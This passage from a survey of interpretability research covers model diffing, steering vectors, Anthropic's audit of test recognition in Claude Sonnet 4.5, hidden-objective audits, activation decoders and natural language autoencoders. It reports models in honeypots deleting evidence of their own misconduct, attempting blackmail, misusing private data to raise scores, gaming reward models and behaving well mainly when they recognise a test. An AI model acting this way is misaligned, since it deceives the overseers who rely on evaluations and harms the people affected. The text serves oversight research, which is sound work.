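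In a related experiment, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when they added it to a distilled reasoning model built from Llama. Adding the same direction to Llama itself did not cause backtracking. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model used a representation it already had. A comparison of decoder norms could easily label such a direction as shared and miss the change. The hybrid for this same pair of models recovered almost none of the gap, as one would expect if the base model had the representation but not the behaviour.

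### Models with different architectures

New models often have a new architecture and no close predecessor to compare with. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied crosscoders to unrelated models, beginning with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They matched up stretches of text, because the two models divide text into tokens differently. To counter the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents, they reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary before training for latents exclusive to one model or the other, and prevented those latents from contributing to the other model's reconstruction.

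The reserved latents included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers added the first latent's direction, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they subtracted it, Qwen answered more truthfully. In a second comparison, they found a latent they had not been looking for, which controls refusals on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they added its direction, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

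Reserved latents are exclusive to one model because training makes them so, and their exclusivity is therefore no longer evidence of a difference. To check exclusivity another way, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and tested whether steering with a translated latent had the same effect. The latents named above passed this exclusivity check. But most of the latents that the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommended the method only as a first screen. Results also varied between training runs, with the Communist Party latent appearing in all five and the American exceptionalism latent in four. An exclusive latent also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well represent alignment with the Chinese government, but along a direction that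 doesn't correspond to Qwen's.

### What a difference leaves unexplained

A list of differences between two models does not explain how training produced them. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented medical chatbot. The chatbot recommends urgent help in 90 per cent of emergencies, but only 20 per cent after its developers instruct it to reason step by step. Separate explanations of the two versions might show that the second gives more weight to words like "mild", but would not establish that these words caused the bad advice, or that the new instruction, rather than unrelated drift, made them matter more.

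Ciaperoni and colleagues argued that researchers should explain the change itself, and listed requirements for such an explanation. For example, researchers should compare the real intervention with a placebo, test the proposed cause by altering it, and use intermediate versions of the model to find out when the cause first appeared. No existing method meets all the requirements, though Ciaperoni and colleagues said that current tools meet some. OpenAI's persona study comes fairly close. Wang and colleagues used models trained on correct advice as a control, steered models toward and away from the toxic persona, and varied the proportion of bad data. They did not trace how 6,000 pieces of bad advice made the persona more active, or how the persona leads to a particular answer. They thought that this might require work on circuits.

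The most important limit of diffing for safety is that it leaves out whatever the two models share. Reading only the changed lines of a program is sensible if someone has already checked the rest, but nobody has checked the rest of a language model. If an earlier model already misled its users and the new one does so in the same way, even a perfect diff would miss it. Comparing a model with an unrelated one can expose some of the traits that an earlier and a later version share, as it did with Qwen, but not a trait that both unrelated models learned from similar training text. The shared part matters even when diffing succeeds. The toxic persona came from GPT-4o's original training and, if Venhoff and colleagues are right, the reasoning steps that the hybrid triggered were in the base model all along. In both cases diffing showed what fine-tuning had made more active, but the mechanism itself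 is in the part that diffing was supposed to let researchers skip.

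## Steering and feature search in alignment audits

After a model diff, researchers still have to work out what the changes mean. They can also start with a property they already care about, such as honesty, and look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it. They then strengthen or weaken that direction and watch how the model's behaviour changes. They don't have to know which components compute the property or how later layers use it. In 2025 Anthropic used this approach to find out whether a new model was behaving well in safety tests only because it recognised them as tests.

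### Finding a direction for a concept

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this top-down approach in *Representation Engineering*. They thought that circuit analysis had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones, and they doubted that circuits could fully explain a network, even in principle. They cited the Hydra effect as part of their evidence, arguing that if a network keeps working after losing a whole layer, a purely circuit-based account of it cannot be right. That seems too strong. The circuit for GPT-2 small includes backup heads, so a circuit can describe redundancy, though this makes the description longer. Still, the untidiness of circuits was clearly one motive for top-down work from the start, well over a year before DeepMind cut back its SAE research.

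The simplest way to get a steering vector is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract:

v = activation on the prompt with the concept − activation on the prompt without it

Anthropic later used the pair "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation at the last token is (3, 1) for the first prompt and (1, 2) for the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction v = (2, −1). If the activation on a new text is x = (4, 1), the dot product x·v = 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7 measures how strongly the model represents the text as fictional, assuming that v captures the difference between fictional and real scenarios.

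A researcher who wants the model to treat the text as real can subtract v. Doing so once gives (2, 2), and the product falls to 2. Doing so twice gives (0, 3), and the product becomes −3, so the activation now points towards "real". To remove the concept and go no further, the researcher can project it out:

x − (x·v / ‖v‖²) v = (4, 1) − (7/5) × (2, −1) = (1.2, 2.4)

This brings the product to exactly 0.

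A single pair of prompts may also differ in accidental ways, so Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128 examples. To find a direction for truthfulness, they asked the model how much truthfulness each statement contained, paired up the activations and took the differences. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. This gives a line but doesn't show which end means "true", so they used a few labelled examples to identify that end and to choose the best layer.

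Zou and colleagues tried the method on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test whose questions invite common misconceptions. The answer to which LLaMA-2-Chat 70B gave the highest probability was right 29.9 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the truthfulness direction raised this to between 65.9 and 69.8 per cent, depending on the examples used to find the direction. They concluded that the model often knew the right answer and was being dishonest. However, asking the model to rate how true each answer was gave 59.2 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't require looking inside the model. The most probable answer may also reflect what people commonly write more than what the model would assert if asked directly.

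Reading a direction in this way shows only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues recommended three further experiments: adding or subtracting the direction to see whether behaviour changes, removing it to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after complete removal to see whether it is sufficient. They also warned that a direction that works well for reading may work badly for control, as AxBench later found with linear probes.

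### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the new model and its safety tests, describes what the company believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. One of the tests used 100 honeypots, invented situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. For example, the model might read emails showing that a company plans to replace it unless sales reach a target, and that nobody will check the sales records. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but in more than 80 per cent of the honeypots it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

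Discarding those responses and scoring the rest would work only if the model always mentioned a test when it recognised one, so Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of recognition inside the model. They trained an SAE on its middle layer and compared an early training snapshot with the final model. Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most on the safety tests. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only while the model was reading the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. Activity on ordinary documents hardly changed.

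They also exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one, working with the logits of each possible next token:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If a token has a logit of 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, setting α to 1 gives it a logit of 3. With Sonnet 4 as the old model and Sonnet 4.5 as the new one, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one honeypot, it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 tended to recognise the test, but too weakly for this to appear in its normal answer.

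To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, including the fictional and real scenarios above and a pair that described the assistant as either being tested or having a conversation. The researchers then reran the tests for each vector, subtracting it at every token.

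| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but not all of them made it misbehave. Google DeepMind later described the audit as revealing misalignment at a rate of roughly 8 per cent, which was the result for the most effective vector. Most of the others gave between 0 and 5 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is good evidence that recognising the tests had suppressed some misbehaviour, but it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. That rate could be lower if steering itself caused some of the bad actions, or higher if the vectors removed only part of the recognition.

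Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. The honeypot results alone are weak evidence for this, because with 100 prompts the gap between 8 or 9 per cent and Sonnet 4's 11 per cent could easily be chance. The research sabotage test is more persuasive, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 per cent of those scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only one or a few of 50, even with steering. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was also more easily pushed into misbehaving than the final model, which suggests that later training had improved its conduct in other ways too.

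DeepMind also noted that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite the field's enormous investment in SAEs. The comparison was not quite even, because Anthropic scaled all the SAE latents to the same length but not the vectors from prompt pairs, so some differences may reflect how strongly each vector steered the model. In a second experiment, where another model played out longer, multi-turn scenarios with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic singled out two vectors for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour at once. One was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content. The SAE had also helped draw attention to the problem.

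### Ruling out side effects

Steering disturbs a model, which might then delete files for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic's main check was to steer with ten randomly chosen SAE latents. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots, so steering strongly in an arbitrary direction was not enough to produce the same effects. But the researchers matched the random latents in length to the other latents, not to the vectors from prompt pairs, so the check is weaker for those vectors. They also chose the steering strength by trial and error, seeking the largest visible effect that did not badly degrade the output, and discarded responses that a classifier marked as garbled. These steps would catch a model that had stopped making sense but could miss one that was reasoning slightly worse.

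One honeypot shows how hard it can be to interpret the effects of steering. The emails revealed that a scan would soon expose the model's own misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record during a maintenance window. Without steering, the model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the vector for testing versus conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The change suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do. Anthropic thought the model might have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering might have impaired its reasoning.

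Impaired reasoning is a less likely explanation in another case. When researchers suppressed the latent for fake or suspicious content, the model wrote that using a set of private user data would break the rules, then used the data anyway to improve its score.

A vector may also represent more than its label suggests. If one direction combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic considered this unlikely, because none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour and the latents do not appear to represent ethics. But the latent for suspicious content is active on false statements and makes words such as "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make the model less wary of a harmful request whether or not it suspects a test. That would be consistent with the researchers' observation that the model mostly complied with harmful instructions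 and leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own aims.

The team also looked for evidence that did not depend on steering. For each of the 100 honeypots, it sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot, which occasionally misbehaved without any intervention. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four latents first found by diffing predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The latents therefore probably play some part in the model's normal behaviour but explain little of its variation.

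### Searching for a hidden goal

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had believed the honeypots were real, so there was no correct answer to check the audit against. Researchers can create a correct answer by giving a model a hidden goal and asking colleagues to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores rather than a set of separate habits.

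Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three had access to its weights and training data, and they found the hidden goal using SAEs, unusual prompts and analysis of that data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the goal.

The result shows that an audit can uncover a goal of this kind, but access to the training data makes the contribution of SAEs hard to isolate. A team can use an SAE to trace odd behaviour to its source if a latent that is active during the behaviour is also active on the documents that taught it. But once the team has some idea what to search for, a semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, might find the same documents without looking inside the model. Google DeepMind nevertheless counted extracting a hidden goal among the discoveries for which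 SAEs had been useful. The warning by Minder and colleagues about model organisms may also apply here.

A later experiment partly addressed whether auditors need access to the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on an automated benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, a tool trained to describe an activation in words, did better than agents with other tools and could succeed even without the training data.

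### Internal evidence in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic has since made such descriptions a regular part of its audits. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, an investigator based on Claude searched for differences between transcripts and descriptions of the model's activations, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In a simulated emotional support conversation, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the exchange as a graded test, although neither side had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the model apparently left out a caveat that it represented as important, or made something up while representing it as invented.

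In one pattern found in Sonnet 4.5, the model apparently recognised a test, did not mention it and behaved well. In another, it apparently believed its environment was fake and carried out an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic did not regard any of the patterns as a sign of significant misalignment. The investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, so the findings show what can happen but not how often.

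Other audits that year covered different properties. *Overview*, an outside summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers found positive emotions made the model act more impulsively and negative ones made it more cautious. In the card for Mythos 5, summarized in *Claude Fable 5*, researchers concluded from internal evidence that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it carried them out. If so, better instructions alone may not prevent such actions, because the model is not simply mistaken about what it is allowed to do.

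Anthropic has also begun to report how often its models recognise tests. A second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the recognition to something the model chose to do. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) pointed out that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema's main complaint was that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition had changed the model's behaviour, or whether it had made the behaviour better or worse. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had included an attempt at such an estimate. Researchers can use descriptions of activations to find things that nobody thought to look for, but they still have to change something in the model or the prompt to measure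 an effect.

Changing the prompt can sometimes alter whether a model thinks it is being tested, without the side effects of steering. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, that added one line to a honeypot stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The method works mainly in one direction, because it is much easier to tell a model that a situation is a test than to convince a suspicious model that it is not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its safety assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

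### How recognition changes behaviour

If subtracting a vector changes what a model does, and checks rule out side effects as the cause, then activity along that direction affects the behaviour. The experiment does not show what produced the activity or which later components respond to it. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand how recognising a test made Sonnet 4.5 behave better. In the longer scenarios, bad behaviour tended to be more common when the model talked less about tests. One internal representation might both lead the model to mention a test and restrain it, in which case deleting the mention would leave the restraint in place. Or the mention itself might restrain the model, since the model goes on to read its own words. An auditor could then remove the restraint by deleting the mention and letting the model continue.

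Anthropic favoured a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test may just remind the model of its ethical principles. When the researchers compared snapshots, they had found no latents related to deception or secrecy, though they said this was far from conclusive. Even if the innocent explanation is right, the tests would underestimate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

But recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how AI systems respond to evaluation, quotes a 2026 finding by Google DeepMind researchers that the effect depends on how a model interprets the environment's purpose. When Gemini treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest, it acted unethically more often. Subtracting a test-recognition vector from such a model could make it look safer than usual, and an auditor who expected the pattern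 found in Sonnet 4.5 would misread the result.

Anthropic suggested that circuit-finding methods might eventually explain the mechanism, but current methods would struggle with these scenarios. The prompts can include a long series of emails, which would make an attribution graph unwieldy, and the graph would not show how attention picks out the suspicious details. Without an explanation, auditors have to repeat the steering experiment on each new model, because they can't reliably predict from the Sonnet 4.5 result how strongly its successors will respond, or in which direction.

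## Models trained to describe another model's activations

With steering and SAEs, people still have to decide what a direction in a model's activations represents. Several groups have instead trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. One reason, according to *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), is that networks are so complex that explaining them by hand does not scale.

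### Asking questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced an early version, LatentQA, in 2024. Training a model to answer questions about activations requires activations whose meaning is already known, which they got by putting the answer in the prompt. A researcher might tell a model to talk like a pirate, run it on a conversation and record its activations. A second copy of the model, the decoder, receives those activations with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and is trained to give the known answer. Some of the activations come only from the conversation after the instruction, so the decoder has to detect the instruction's effects. A later study, *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, reports that its attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint failed.

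In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, which they called activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The second task needs no labelling, because any text supplies the answers. The full training set had about a million examples.

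The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's computation, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), then v is rescaled to length 5 and added to h, giving (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its original length.

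Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows instructions hidden in an encoded string, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method of that kind scored 52. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle scored lower than a method that needs no access to internals and has the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is".

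An oracle might answer correctly by recovering the prompt from the activations and reasoning from that text alone. Li and colleagues had raised this objection to LatentQA, and found that its decoders did little better than chance on a test designed to rule out this strategy. Karvonen and colleagues built a similar test. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as favourite food. On the open models, accuracy was about 5 per cent for an untrained oracle and 14 per cent for a fully trained one. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 35 per cent. The oracles were evidently recovering some information that was not in the prompt, but not much of it, since the fine-tuned models got over 80 per cent right when asked directly.

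The researchers acknowledged that oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty. They also said the method trades mechanistic understanding for convenience, because an oracle gives an answer without showing how it reached it.

### Passing the answer through a few concepts

The predictive concept decoder, which Huang and colleagues built at the research lab Transluce, makes it possible to inspect what an answer depends on. An encoder first reduces each activation a to a short list of concepts:

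encoded activation = W₂ × TopK(W₁ × a + b)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and b is a bias. Multiplying the activation by W₁ gives it a score for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector. A decoder then answers questions using only that vector. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions.

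Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the first 32. The encoder compresses Llama's activations on the middle 16, and the decoder predicts the last 16. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

On age and gender, two kinds of assumption left out of training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. Huang and colleagues also asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about while reading jailbreaks. When the jailbreak presented a dangerous request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50 per cent of the time, and no rival method, including asking Llama itself, reached 30 per cent. In another test, Llama was given the answer to a question about a large prime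 number as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, while the decoders usually revealed the hint.

The list of concepts offers a way to check the decoder's surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts and responsibility. This is weak support, because that description also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence is stronger for Llama's mistaken claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related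 to dates corrected the error.

Supporters present this approach as a third way between seeking to explain a network fully from the bottom up and judging methods by their results on safety tasks. They argue that an assistant trained on enough data to predict a model's behaviour would have to learn how the model works. People could then ask it questions with testable answers, and the bottleneck would tie those answers to what the assistant had learned. The assistant should improve with more data and computing power.

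The method combines parts of both positions, but the full understanding would be inside the assistant, a neural network that nobody can read. People would see only what fits through the bottleneck, and in Huang and colleagues' results so far, the decoder sometimes did much worse with the bottleneck than without it. Removing it more than tripled the decoder's score on one of the three jailbreaks, and the decoder was also best at revealing the secret hint without it. The concepts stopped becoming much more interpretable after roughly 100 million tokens of training. When the researchers planted known concepts in Llama's activations, a standard SAE found more relevant concepts than their method did.

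### From an activation to words and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to describe activations without training questions that have known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so descriptions are judged by how closely the reconstructor can recover the activation from them.

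Starting from unmodified copies made training unstable and produced nonsensical descriptions. The researchers therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Reinforcement learning followed: the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training favoured those that gave the closest reconstructions. The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

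1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find things they had not thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

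The main test used the model organism with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives success rates for AI agents without access to the training data. Agents with an NLA found the hidden aim in only 12 to 15 per cent of runs, but agents with other tools, including SAEs, found it in less than 3 per cent. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs reading a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models at all.

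Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for unspoken recognition of tests in Opus 4.6. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. The share of transcripts counted was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never mentioned being tested. It was 4 per cent on a sample of real coding sessions. The measure misses some cases, because on a blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested.

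### Invented descriptions

Many statements in these descriptions are false. Given the line of verse about a carrot, an NLA quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which were nowhere in the prompt. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions either contradicted the text the model had read or had no support in it. These figures probably overstate the error rate, because a correct statement about what the model was planning might also have no support in the text.

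The same descriptions contained a lot of real information. A separate language model that received only the description classified the original text correctly 79 to 86 per cent of the time, and picked its true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, including some false details. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty, for example, still points the reconstructor towards the right part of history. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, invented details and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their own NLAs stayed roughly flat.

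A description may even identify an activation without describing it, as a shelf mark identifies a library book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but were worse than linear probes for classifying the same activations. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying experiment, in which an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B began training on wholly implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true. Normal descriptions may be plausible largely because training starts with sensible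 summaries.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had anticipated some of these problems. They recommended trusting general themes over specific details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, since both were more often true when checked against the text. To test whether the verbaliser's descriptions relied on a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was relying on ordinary meaning. They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

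None of these checks identifies which part of the activation led to a claim. An experiment with edited descriptions comes closer to doing so. The researchers took the description at the end of the carrot line, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made related changes throughout, then passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Steering Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two outputs changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor has learned directions that affect the model, but a reconstructor with good directions for "rabbit" and "mouse" might produce the same result even if the verbaliser had only guessed "rabbit" from the surrounding subject matter.

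Independent evidence is more convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure of test recognition by steering the model towards or away from recognising tests and, separately, by rewriting prompts to be more realistic. The measure generally moved in the expected direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, accepts that some internal state must track the difference between tests and real use, but this does not mean that the wording of any particular description is accurate.

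Researchers can also test NLAs on facts that they know but the text does not state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes using English essays by native speakers of nine different languages to see whether descriptions reveal the writer's native language. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied NLAs to the difference in activations between a model with a secret word and the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

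Lek and colleagues proposed changing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly places it on the east–west line. East and west average to zero, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and the verbaliser gets no reward for it under the original scheme. In Flow-NLA, their version, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between east and north, the description helps by ruling out north. On three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions gained much of the same useful information, with a smaller increase in made-up claims. But the reward still depends on recovering the activation, so a false claim that helps with this can be rewarded.

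### The J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic announced a method that reads words from activations without training a model to write them. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when one slightly changes each input. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

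J(ℓ) = average of (change in a final-layer activation / change in the activation at layer ℓ)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, and the effects at the same token and all later ones. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), and then by the matrix that normally produces the model's logits, ranks every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in one context.

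Each token has its own direction at each layer. The researchers use the term J-space for what a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can represent together. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for deliberate thought and speech.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the sizes of the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

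To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activation, the team derived concept directions by other means, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

| Task | J-space share of the direction's variance | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
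| Answering through an unstated step | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the second task, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swap from altering the J-space in later layers. The first result is less surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, but the second shows that the same directions also carry steps in the model's reasoning.

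The J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Nobody has measured its share of the computation, which is a different quantity, but other experiments indicate what the J-space leaves out. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions, but the most extensive removal reduced accuracy on multi-step questions almost to zero.

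For safety work, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model organism that tries to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions, but never in a comparison model. They also removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 took a blackmail test. The rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

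The lens's output is a fixed calculation on the activation, so it can't invent a story as a verbaliser can. A researcher can also remove the direction behind any word to see what changes. But the lens gives only single tokens and doesn't show how they relate. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to supply the sentence, and some lists make no sense even to the researchers. The lens also doesn't show which of the model's components caused a word to appear. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space altogether, as the fluent Spanish did.

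## Sparse models and weight decomposition as routes to complete circuits

Some researchers still want the full mechanism behind a model's answers, down to the individual weights. A team at OpenAI trained new models with so few connections that a person can follow them one by one. Another team, at the company Goodfire, looked for a better way to divide up the weights of ordinary models.

Both projects responded directly to messy circuits. The OpenAI team argued that circuits built from learned latents look simple because they leave out computations that nobody fully understands, so the circuits may partly reflect the tool used to learn the latents. The Goodfire team objected that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network it imitates, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the network's weights.

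### Training with most weights at zero

Anthropic's abandoned attempt to train models without superposition had limited how many neurons could be active at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections instead. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly all weights are non-zero, so every neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

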